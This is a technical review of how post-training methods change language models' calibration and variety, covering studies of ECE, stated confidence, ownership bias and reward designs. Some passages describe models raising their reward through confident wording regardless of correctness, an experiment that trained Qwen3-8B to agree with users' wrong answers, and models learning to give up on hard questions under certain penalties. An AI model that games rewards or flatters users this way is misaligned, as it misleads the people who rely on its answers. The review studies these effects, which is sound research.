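*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt listed the possible answers with letters, and the researchers compared the probability the model gave each letter with how often it was right. The largest models were well calibrated on MMLU and on BIG Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. They were also well calibrated on TruthfulQA, where Nakkiran and colleagues' theory would suggest poor calibration. The prompt format may explain this, because it shows the model the true answer next to the popular misconception.

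Kadavath and colleagues also tested a format in which "none of the above" replaced the last option. Accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

In a quick side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested a model trained with RLHF. It looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.90 into 0.71, and 0.99 into 0.86. RLHF seems to have made the probabilities too extreme while mostly preserving their order, as it would if the reward were the base model's own log-probability. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

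OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known figures. On a subset of MMLU, GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. Post-training didn't make the model less knowledgeable, since both versions did about equally well on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, and accuracy on TruthfulQA improved greatly. OpenAI withheld details of its training method, so outsiders can't tell which part of post-training raised the ECE.

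Developers now rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. Most newer evidence comes from outside researchers, who need access to both versions of a model and so work mainly with open-weight models.

### Token probabilities before and after tuning

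Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the plain prompt they used for the base model and once with its chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into the user's and the assistant's turns. People normally use tuned models with the template, so earlier comparisons had mixed the effect of the template with the effect of the training. The table shows accuracy and ECE.

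| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8%, 0.066 | 68.8%, 0.118 | 69.1%, 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0%, 0.057 | 78.6%, 0.080 | 79.3%, 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7%, 0.043 | 69.8%, 0.240 | 73.0%, 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4%, 0.040 | 82.1%, 0.113 | 83.2%, 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5%, 0.062 | 57.0%, 0.384 | 58.1%, 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0%, 0.103 | 74.4%, 0.223 | 74.5%, 0.245 |
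| Average | 68.1%, 0.062 | 71.8%, 0.193 | 72.9%, 0.220 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 of ECE. The Brier score, which measures both accuracy and calibration, also got worse for every model. Its average rose from 0.153 to 0.217 with tuning and to 0.232 with the template, so the extra accuracy didn't make up for the overconfidence.

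The change in ECE varied a lot between models. With tuning and the template, it rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. A model that is completely certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate. Gemma 3 4B's error rate was 0.419, so it must have been close to certain of almost every answer, including the ones it got wrong.

(Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they counted the probabilities of all four options, but Gemma's figure fits a count of top answers much better. Counting all four would halve the ECE of a completely certain model, to about 0.21. OpenAI's plot for GPT-4 does cover all four options, so its 0.074 isn't directly comparable with the table.)

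Within each family, the larger model had a lower ECE after tuning, but mostly because it made fewer mistakes. ECE was a little over half the error rate for both Llama models, 80 to 90% of it for both Qwen models, and almost all of it for both Gemma models. The developer therefore seems to matter more than model size, although three families are too few to be sure.

The template's effect is harder to interpret because the chat prompt also had slightly different wording, and the researchers didn't run the base models with a template. The 2.7-point difference could come from the markers, the wording, or the way a tuned model responds to both together.

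*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) found the same effect of tuning in three other pairs of models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It used MMLU, the school science test ARC-Easy, and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The ECE of the answer probabilities rose for every pair on every test. On MMLU, tuning made two of the models more confident but barely changed their accuracy. Mistral-7B's accuracy went from 59.6% to 59.7% while its ECE rose from 0.012 to 0.223, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy went from 71.8% to 71.7% while its ECE rose from 0.044 to 0.213.

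Results are less consistent on other tasks. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many tuned models were overconfident in their open-ended answers, but some were underconfident. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs on sorting users' messages by what the user wants. Five models were worse calibrated after tuning and three were better. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066, even though tuning had made the same model worse calibrated on all of Proskurina and colleagues' exams.

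This reversal may be partly due to how the intent study measured confidence, which it estimated only approximately from free text. The study's prompts also contained no solved examples. Documents don't usually begin with an instruction and no examples, so the base model's high ECE may partly reflect an unsuitable prompt. Comparing the two versions on such a prompt measures both their calibration and their ability to handle the format.

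### Confidence in the model's own answers

A base model has no explicit way to tell text it wrote from text someone else supplied. Kadavath and colleagues pointed this out in 2022 and suggested that models might be overconfident about their own samples. A chat template marks who wrote what, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could test whether authorship affects confidence.

They gave each tuned model a question and one of its four options as a proposed answer, then asked whether that answer was right. In one version, the proposed answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, and in the other it appeared in the user's message. They repeated this for every option, so exactly a quarter of the proposed answers were right in each version.

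The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. Average confidence was higher by 16 percentage points as measured by the probability of the token "true", by 18 points in stated percentages, and by 27 points on the seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". On that scale, the difference was 46 points for Qwen3 30B but less than 3 for Llama 3.1 70B. ECE was also higher in all eighteen combinations of model and measure, significantly so in fifteen.

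Only one option per question is correct, so a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was 135–243% when the user supplied the answers and 198–315% when they appeared in the assistant's turn.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this greater confidence in the model's own answers ownership bias. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, since a model that simply agreed with users would be more confident in their answers. The researchers interpret the bias as a form of self-consistency, in which the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in it.

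This inference is sensible in ordinary use, because a model that gets 73% of MMLU right should be more confident in an answer it chose than in someone else's guess. But in this experiment the researchers put options in the assistant's turn that the model hadn't chosen, so whether an answer appeared to be the model's own was unrelated to whether it was correct. The experiment shows that the models respond to the label, but it probably overstates how much the label worsens their calibration in normal conversations.

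The bias also appeared when models judged one open-ended answer per question. When the answer was in the assistant's turn, average ECE for the probability of "true" was higher by 0.142 on GSM8K, 0.071 on TruthfulQA, and 0.063 on a version of MMLU without listed options. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, showed increases of 0.077 to 0.113 on the ordinary MMLU.

Other experiments also found that attribution affects whether models keep their answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models favoured their first answer when they had to decide again, but not when the researchers attributed that answer to another model. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models read counterarguments to their answers. They changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often, on average, when the prompt claimed that the model itself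 had written the counterargument in an earlier session.

The proposed remedy follows directly from the experiment and requires no retraining. After the model answers, a program copies the answer into a new user message and, in the same message, asks for the model's confidence in it. The table gives the average ECE across the six models.

| Confidence measure | Base model | Tuned, answer in assistant's turn | Tuned, answer in user's message |
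|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Seven-step scale | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

Moving the answer improves calibration on every measure, but the average tuned model becomes better calibrated than the base model only on the seven-step scale. For the probability of "true", the tuned model's ECE is still twice the base model's. The benefit also varies by model. Qwen3 30B's ECE on the seven-step scale fell from 0.567 to 0.131, while the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B's stated percentages fell only from 0.414 to 0.394.

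Even with the answer in the user's message, the tuned models' forecasts aren't very good. Giving every option a probability of 25% would yield an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.188. The tuned models' Brier scores averaged 0.208 for the probability of "true", 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for the seven-step scale, so only the seven-step scale beat this baseline, and only slightly.

### Stated confidence against token probability

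If tuning damages a model's token probabilities, asking the model to state its confidence may be a good alternative. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that for tuned models such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token probability, often with about half the expected calibration error.

The 2026 results are less favourable. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence was worse calibrated after tuning for all six models, both as percentages and on the seven-step scale. In Proskurina and colleagues' study, tuning reduced the ECE of stated confidence in six of nine cases. However, the tuned models' stated confidence never had a lower ECE than their answer probabilities, though the two were equal for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy.

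Llama-3.1-8B shows why tuning can seem to improve stated confidence.

| Exam | Version | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Base | 82.2% | 49.2% | 0.330 |
| ARC-Easy | Tuned | 82.2% | 90.4% | 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | Base | 70.8% | 46.8% | 0.240 |
| CommonsenseQA | Tuned | 75.9% | 91.1% | 0.159 |
| MMLU | Base | 64.1% | 48.2% | 0.166 |
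| MMLU | Tuned | 68.4% | 91.8% | 0.237 |

The base model's average confidence was a little under 50% on every exam, and the tuned model's was a little over 90%. Neither average followed the exam's difficulty. Tuning therefore improved ECE on the easiest exam, where 90% happened to be close to the actual accuracy, and worsened it on the hardest. The lower ECE on the easiest exam doesn't mean the model became better at judging its answers.

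The same pattern can explain why the two 2026 studies disagree. Suppose a tuned model states 90% confidence in any answer it has to rate. Proskurina and colleagues asked for confidence only in the model's own top answer. If that answer is right 80% of the time, the ECE is 0.10. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options, only one of which is correct, so the same 90% confidence gives an ECE of 0.65. Any general rise in stated confidence above 25% therefore increases ECE under the second design but may reduce it under the first. Tian and colleagues also had models rate their own answers, which favours stated confidence in the same way.

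How researchers measure token probability also matters. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* reused Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct, with five tuned models and four sets of questions. The researchers kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the probability of the answer's tokens in several contexts, including after the question alone and after the full prompt that had produced the answer.

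The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question, which was usually too low, and 0.732 after the full prompt, which was always too high. The bare question doesn't include a request for a short guess, so the model probably gives much of its probability to other kinds of reply, such as full sentences. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the context changed which measure had the lower ECE.

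The context also affected how well token probability separated right answers from wrong ones. After the bare question, a right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one 57% of the time, compared with 70% for stated confidence. After the full prompt, the figure for token probability rose to 76%. Most of this increase came from the instruction, and little came from where the answer began.

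These choices probably don't explain everything, because stated confidence had a higher average ECE (0.433) than token probability in every context (about 0.3). Most of these models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, whereas Tian and colleagues tested some of the largest chatbots of 2023, and larger models may state their confidence more accurately. Tian and colleagues also estimated some token probabilities by sampling free-text answers, which is harder than comparing the letters A to D.

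For the open models in these studies, letter probabilities are the safer choice on multiple-choice questions with visible options. For free text, the better measure depends on the model and on the prompt before the answer, so the conflicting results don't establish which measure is better in general.

### What a released pair mixes together

Post-training introduces new example responses, new training objectives and usually a chat format, so comparing a developer's base model with its tuned version measures the combined effect of these changes. Running the tuned model without its chat template removes only part of the format's effect, because the model was still trained on conversations.

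Models called "instruction-tuned" are also trained with different recipes. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that the Qwen3 models' training ends with reinforcement learning, and that further supervised fine-tuning can restore their calibration. The rise in Qwen3's ECE therefore does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning on instructions. The differences between the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families suggest that the recipe matters, but finding the responsible step requires experiments that change one step at a time.

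Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, warn that developers may have trained recent base models such as Llama and Mistral on the output of other language models. They therefore preferred davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, for their own study of writing style. A base model trained on chatbot replies may already have some of a tuned model's habits, in which case comparing the two would underestimate the effect of tuning.

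Exam questions in the pretraining data could have the opposite effect. If a base model was trained on many multiple-choice questions with their answers, its good calibration may come partly from that practice and not from ordinary text alone. This is a realistic concern even for older models, because OpenAI deliberately included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's pretraining data, and parts of BIG Bench got in by accident.

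Chatbot text in the pretraining data can't explain why the early base models were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues published their results in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, and the vast majority of GPT-4's pretraining data dates from before October 2021.

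## Experiments that change the training and measure calibration

Some researchers have trained models with a changed reward or an added step to find out which part of training makes a model overconfident. They report less harm to calibration than some of their titles suggest. Rewarding only correct answers makes a model more confident, but also more accurate on questions like those in its training, so its expected calibration error (ECE) can fall. Adding a squared penalty on stated confidence greatly improves calibration on such questions and helps less on others.

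### Preference training

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the overconfidence of RLHF and DPO models to what it calls preference collapse. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response to another. A model that matched these preferences would give that response 70% of the pair's combined probability, but trained models tend to give it more. The tilt formula predicts this. If the base model gives the two responses equal probability and β is 0.1, the optimal model makes the preferred one about 4,800 times as likely as the other. Xiao and colleagues argue that the same tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

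They measured ECEs of 0.142 to 0.201 for four models on a mix of three exams. The models were Vicuna-7B, which they describe as trained with RLHF, and DPO versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 2 7B and Mistral 7B. But they picked these models for their poor calibration, and the official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests. They also didn't vary the amount of collapse, so the experiment supports their explanation only loosely. The comparison of Zephyr models based on Mistral-7B is better evidence that DPO harms calibration.

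Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, look for the cause of overconfidence in reward models that favour confident wording. With such a reward model, a language model can raise its score by wording its answers confidently, whether or not they are correct. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, summarise the remedy as calibrating the reward model itself during RLHF.

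### Training a model to agree with wrong answers

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded confident wording on purpose. In 3,000 trivia prompts, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked Qwen3-8B whether it agreed. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 point for contradicting the user, and earned 0.2 for a neutral reply. Words such as "definitely" and "absolutely" could add up to half a point. Sahoo trained the model with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

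Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 before training with the sycophantic reward and 0.103 after it. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on correct trivia answers gave 0.099. If the sycophantic reward had no effect, a difference of 0.006 or more would occur about 38% of the time.

This doesn't show that training for sycophancy is harmless, though. Before training, the model corrected the user in two of the three prompts Sahoo sampled, so GRPO had few agreeable replies to reinforce. The MMLU questions also didn't include a user's opinion, so a model that had learned to give in to users could still answer them as before. Qwen3-8B also isn't a base model in the sense used here. Sahoo calls it both raw pretrained and instruction-tuned, but the model released under that name has already gone through post-training,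 which may have already harmed its calibration.

### Rewarding only correct answers

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that RLVR makes models severely overconfident. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO and no KL penalty, then tested it on five sets of problems. They measured confidence from token probabilities and, with a different prompt, from a number the model stated after its answer. The last column shows how often a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one.

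| Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before RLVR | 49.0% | 0.311 | 79.6% |
| Token probability, after RLVR | 60.4% | 0.248 | 74.9% |
| Stated, before RLVR | 46.4% | 0.435 | 60.9% |
| Stated, after RLVR | 57.4% | 0.372 | 53.2% |

ECE fell on both measures. The claim that calibration got worse is based on "positive calibration error", which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. For token probabilities, it rose from 0.312 to 0.362. But the paper's formula makes it a part of ECE, so it can't exceed the ECE of 0.248, and at least one of these figures must be wrong. Average confidence did rise, from about 0.88 to above 0.98, but accuracy rose by about as much. The damage is clearer in the last column, where the model's stated confidence after training was hardly better than chance at separating its right answers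 from its wrong ones.

Ma and colleagues also report ECEs above 0.3 for every "base model" they evaluated on one pair of mathematics contests, but they use "base" for whatever model a training run starts from. The models they name, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models in "non-thinking" mode, have all been through post-training. The result is therefore not evidence about models trained only to predict text, and it doesn't contradict the good calibration of base models in earlier experiments.

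Their token-based confidence is also an odd measure. The paper defines it as the probability of the whole response, but a 300-token solution with a probability of 0.99 per token has a total probability of about 0.05. An average of 0.88 suggests that they averaged over tokens in some way. That would measure how predictable the wording is, which needn't match the chance that the final answer is right.

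Ma and colleagues also overstate their theoretical case. They state that without extra terms to preserve variety, the best possible model always gives a single response. But in their appendix they confirm Dymetman's point that every mix of correct responses earns the same maximum reward.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same model and a wider range of tests. After RLVR on mathematics, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.344 to 0.315 on eight mathematics tests but rose from 0.469 to 0.515 on eight tests of general knowledge and reasoning. About two thirds of that rise came from one reasoning benchmark, where accuracy fell from 53% to 29%. Most plausibly, RLVR leaves a model's stated confidence at about the same level everywhere, so calibration depends on whether the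 model has become better or worse at the task.

### Penalties that reward honesty and penalties that don't

An obvious fix is to have the model state its confidence and penalize it for the error in that confidence. Whether this helps depends on the penalty formula. Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. The table gives the expected penalty for several stated confidences c, where the outcome o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

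| Stated confidence | Squared penalty, (c − o)² | Absolute penalty, \|c − o\| | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

Under the squared penalty, which is the Brier score, the model's best confidence is 0.7. The expected penalty for that entry is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a confidence of 1. The logarithmic penalty also favours reporting the true probability. The absolute penalty favours exaggeration, like the linear score from the first section, because it is one minus that score. Its expected value is 0.42 at a confidence of 0.7 but only 0.30 at a confidence of 1. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model gives it confidence c, the expected absolute penalty is p + c(1 − 2p). This is a straight line in c, so the best confidence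 is 1 if the answer is more likely right than wrong, and 0 otherwise.

Sahoo proposes this absolute penalty to protect calibration during RLHF, applying it to the probability of the option the model selects. Sahoo argues that the penalty vanishes when confidence equals the outcome. That is true, but a model that doesn't know the outcome minimises its expected penalty by putting all its probability on the likelier outcome. Adding this term would therefore encourage the overconfidence it is meant to prevent.

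Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), also uses an absolute difference, but its target is halfway between the answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of correct answers among the eight the model sampled for that question. If that share is 0.7, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell whether its answer is right has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it states a confidence of 0.7 and 0.15 if it states 0.85, so it still gains by overstating its confidence, though not by going all the way to 1. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) also point out that this isn't a proper scoring rule in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

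The flaw may matter less in training than in theory. When Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, 61% of the usable responses were to questions that the model got right every time or never. For such questions, the calibrated confidence is close to 1 or 0 anyway.

### Paying for accuracy as well as honesty

Training on a proper penalty alone doesn't keep a model accurate. A model that always answers "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 is always wrong, but it is perfectly calibrated and incurs no penalty. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on either the squared or the logarithmic penalty alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four of their datasets.

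Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had proposed the natural fix, which is to add a point for a right answer. The reward is then 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. An honest model with a chance p of being right expects

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This is never below zero, the reward for a deliberate error, and it grows with p, so the model gains by trying its best and by being honest. However, this result depends on how the two terms are weighted. If the penalty counts double, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model does better to give up on those questions.

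Tan and colleagues observed this. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions about supplied documents after the researchers removed two documents at random from each prompt.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and squared penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled squared penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
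| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as one would expect if the model were choosing which questions to give up on. With the logarithmic penalty, the model does better by giving up whenever its chance of success is below about 0.65, and accuracy fell further. But the theory doesn't predict when a model will learn to give up. The doubled penalty barely reduced accuracy on one set of mathematics problems, BigMath, and reduced it to roughly zero on another, DeepMath-103K.

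Rewards that make honesty optimal can still differ in which mistakes they penalize most. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, the single squared penalty lowers the expected reward by 0.04 whether the model says 0.5 or 0.9. One of Tan and colleagues' alternatives gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. Saying 0.7 is still optimal, but saying 0.5 lowers the expected reward by 0.047 and saying 0.9 lowers it by 0.130. Since training never reaches the exact optimum, such a reward should push errors towards underconfidence. Across three small models, the order of the results mostly matched this prediction, and the reward for correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. However, accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions was 33% with the asymmetric reward, compared with 53% with the reward for correctness alone, even though in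 theory the asymmetric reward gave the model no reason to answer wrongly.

### Whether honesty costs accuracy

Ma and colleagues think a single reward can't train a model well for both accuracy and calibration. An overconfident model becomes more accurate by shifting probability towards its right answers. It tends to be more confident in those answers, so its average confidence rises when it should fall to improve calibration. They present this as a proof that the two goals conflict.

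The proof treats accuracy as fixed when deriving how to improve calibration, so it omits a term for the change in accuracy. Suppose a model states 0.9 confidence on its right answers and 0.8 on its wrong ones. If training moves ten percentage points of probability from wrong answers to right ones, average confidence rises by one point and accuracy by ten, so the model becomes less overconfident. When calibration error is measured as the squared gap between average confidence and accuracy, including the missing term removes the conflict entirely.

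The experimental evidence for a trade-off is also weak. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the Brier reward reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.372 to 0.139, while accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.5%. Accuracy rose on three of the five tests and fell on the other two, the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, which have only 30 questions each.

DCPO rewards the reasoning and the answer only for correctness, and the confidence statement only for calibration. It reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128. When Ma and colleagues removed this separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258, so separating the rewards helped in their set-up. Wang and colleagues trained the same model with both methods and found little difference. They measured accuracy and the ECE of stated confidence, and also tested their own method, CalibSFT.

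| Training of Qwen3-8B | Eight mathematics tests | Eight other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 59.3%, 0.344 | 45.4%, 0.469 |
| Correctness reward | 64.2%, 0.315 | 43.9%, 0.515 |
| Brier reward | 65.3%, 0.145 | 44.0%, 0.312 |
| DCPO | 64.7%, 0.122 | 44.0%, 0.324 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5%, 0.142 | 46.4%, 0.255 |
| CalibSFT, then Brier reward | 67.2%, 0.086 | 45.7%, 0.182 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8%, 0.104 | 44.8%, 0.173 |

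Here the Brier reward more than halved the ECE on mathematics and cost no accuracy compared with rewarding correctness alone.

### Teaching a model to use low numbers

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model outputs. Wang and colleagues found that three released models almost always output high values, even for wrong answers, with fewer than 5% of responses below 0.5. The training signal for each value is proportional to how often the model outputs it, so a model that never outputs 0.2 can't learn when 0.2 would be right. Sinha and colleagues found the same proportionality for popular answers.

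Training with the Brier reward didn't solve this. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, a hard problem set, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

CalibSFT is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and replaced the confidence stated in each with the same kind of halfway target that DCPO uses. They then chose 349 responses for each of 100 confidence values, so that low values appeared as often as high ones. They used wrong responses to train only the stated confidence, and right responses to train the problem-solving as well.

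When a question's success rate is 0.7, the targets of 0.85 and 0.35 average out to the calibrated value of 0.7. Supervised training, however, teaches a model to reproduce the individual targets rather than their average. A model that couldn't recognise its own errors would output 0.85 for 70% of its answers and 0.35 for the rest, and its answers would be correct 70% of the time in both cases. Its ECE would be 0.21. Training afterwards with a Brier reward can correct this, because the squared penalty increases with the scatter.

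The equal mix of confidence values can also make a model underconfident. On GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B solves about 95% of the problems, CalibSFT alone raised the ECE from 0.034 to 0.306. Training with the Brier reward then lowered it to 0.028. Wang and colleagues tried CalibSFT with five reinforcement learning methods on 16 tests, and it lowered the ECE in 61 of the 80 combinations of method and test. The average ECE fell for all five methods, both on the mathematics tests and on the others.

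### Questions unlike the training data

Even the best of these combinations, CalibSFT with the Brier reward, was much worse calibrated outside mathematics. Its ECE was 0.086 on the mathematics tests and 0.182 on the others. On PopQA, the model answered 21% of the trivia questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.322.

The lazy forecaster from the first section, which always states the model's average accuracy on each test, would have had a mean Brier score of about 0.19 on the mathematics tests and 0.21 on the others. The trained model scored 0.128 on mathematics, which is much better, and 0.232 on the other tests, which is worse. The forecaster has an advantage in this comparison because its forecasts use each test's actual accuracy, which would not be available in advance.

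Methods for correcting token probabilities have the same difficulty. The simplest is to fit a temperature on labelled questions and apply it afterwards. Xiao and colleagues compared this with calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), which trains the model on 3,000 exam questions with their correct answer letters. The version of CFT they report uses only the ordinary cross-entropy loss, because adding a calibration term made little difference. Each table cell gives the ECE on the exams that supplied the training questions, then on another exam, ARC-Challenge.

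| Model | Untreated | Temperature scaling | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 0.195, 0.121 | 0.113, 0.068 | 0.024, 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142, 0.085 | 0.060, 0.022 | 0.038, 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B, DPO | 0.156, 0.133 | 0.067, 0.116 | 0.054, 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 0.201, 0.132 | 0.080, 0.099 | 0.065, 0.042 |

CFT also raised accuracy on the training exams by one to four percentage points, and a judge model preferred the models' responses about as often as before. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory would suggest this, since cross-entropy is a proper score and the training questions resemble the test questions.

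The result is fragile, though. Jin and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, retested CFT on a similar mix of exams and got an ECE of about 0.24 for all four models. Accuracy rose by 5 to 12 points in these runs, much more than in the original ones. The models may have trained for too long or too aggressively and kept gaining accuracy after their calibration had begun to worsen, as some image classifiers do. Xiao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they also trained on the text of the questions. Llama's accuracy rose from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090 even with a calibration term in the loss.

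Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a limit on accuracy, above which a model can't be perfectly calibrated. Any such limit must come from what the network and its training can achieve, not from accuracy itself, since the lazy forecaster has an ECE of zero at any accuracy. A model trained on the calibration term alone guessed at random, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy.

For the repair, Jin and colleagues used a very different kind of text, the general instructions and responses in the Alpaca dataset. Their method, CALM, gives each token in the vocabulary its own temperature and offset during fine-tuning. One part trains the model on correct responses, and another adjusts the temperatures and offsets to spread out the model's probabilities on held-out text. The table shows the ECE on multiple-choice exams.

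| Model | Untreated | Temperature fitted on exams | Temperature fitted on Alpaca | CALM trained on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2 7B, DPO | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

A temperature fitted on exams calibrated the models very well on exams, but one fitted on Alpaca made calibration worse for two of the four models. CALM trained on Alpaca transferred better to exams, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between runs. When Jin and colleagues trained CALM on exam questions, it did worse than a single fitted temperature for every model.

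Spreading out probabilities isn't a proper scoring rule either. It improves calibration only while the model is overconfident, and nothing in the formula stops it once the model is calibrated. Jin and colleagues chose each method's settings by finding those with the lowest ECE that kept accuracy above 80% of its original level, so the size of the correction still depended on labelled answers.

### Stated confidence and sampled answers

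Brier rewards, DCPO and CalibSFT mainly train the confidence a model states. The reward for correctness can still concentrate its answers. Suppose a model says "influenza, 70%" every time it sees certain symptoms, and influenza is the right diagnosis in 70% of those cases. Its stated confidence is then perfectly calibrated. But 50 sampled answers would all be "influenza", so its confidence measured by sampling is 100%, 30 points too high.

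DCPO makes this split explicit by applying its calibration reward only to the tokens of the confidence statement. The same weights produce both the answer and the statement, so training one can still affect the other. Wang and colleagues report that CalibSFT also improves calibration when they measure confidence from token probabilities or from votes among sampled answers.

CFT and CALM change the answer probabilities directly, but a good result on the letters A to D needn't extend to free text. Jin and colleagues checked this by training on PopQA, then sampling answers to TriviaQA questions and grouping those answers by meaning. CALM lowered the average semantic ECE of the four models from 0.085 before any repair to 0.067, while CFT raised it to 0.111, even with the best of three settings for each model. CALM's improvement came almost entirely from Vicuna and Mistral, and Llama and Olmo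 barely changed.

Even a low semantic ECE wouldn't show that a repair had recovered the base model's distribution, because the metric covers only the share of the most common answer.

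## Tests of whether a steered model can still produce varied outcomes

Most of the experiments so far used questions with one right answer. A request for a random number or a poem has many acceptable answers, so the important property is how the model spreads its probability over them. Post-trained models often put most of their probability on a few outputs, which researchers call mode collapse. Researchers mostly attribute collapse to reward training, but in several experiments supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed at least as much variety.

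### The first reports of mode collapse

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post for the AI safety company Conjecture, the pseudonymous researcher janus described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave much more confident and uniform answers than the base model, davinci. janus originally attributed this to RLHF in the post's title, but changed the title after learning that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on this model. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* explains that OpenAI had used a similar method with the same human feedback data.

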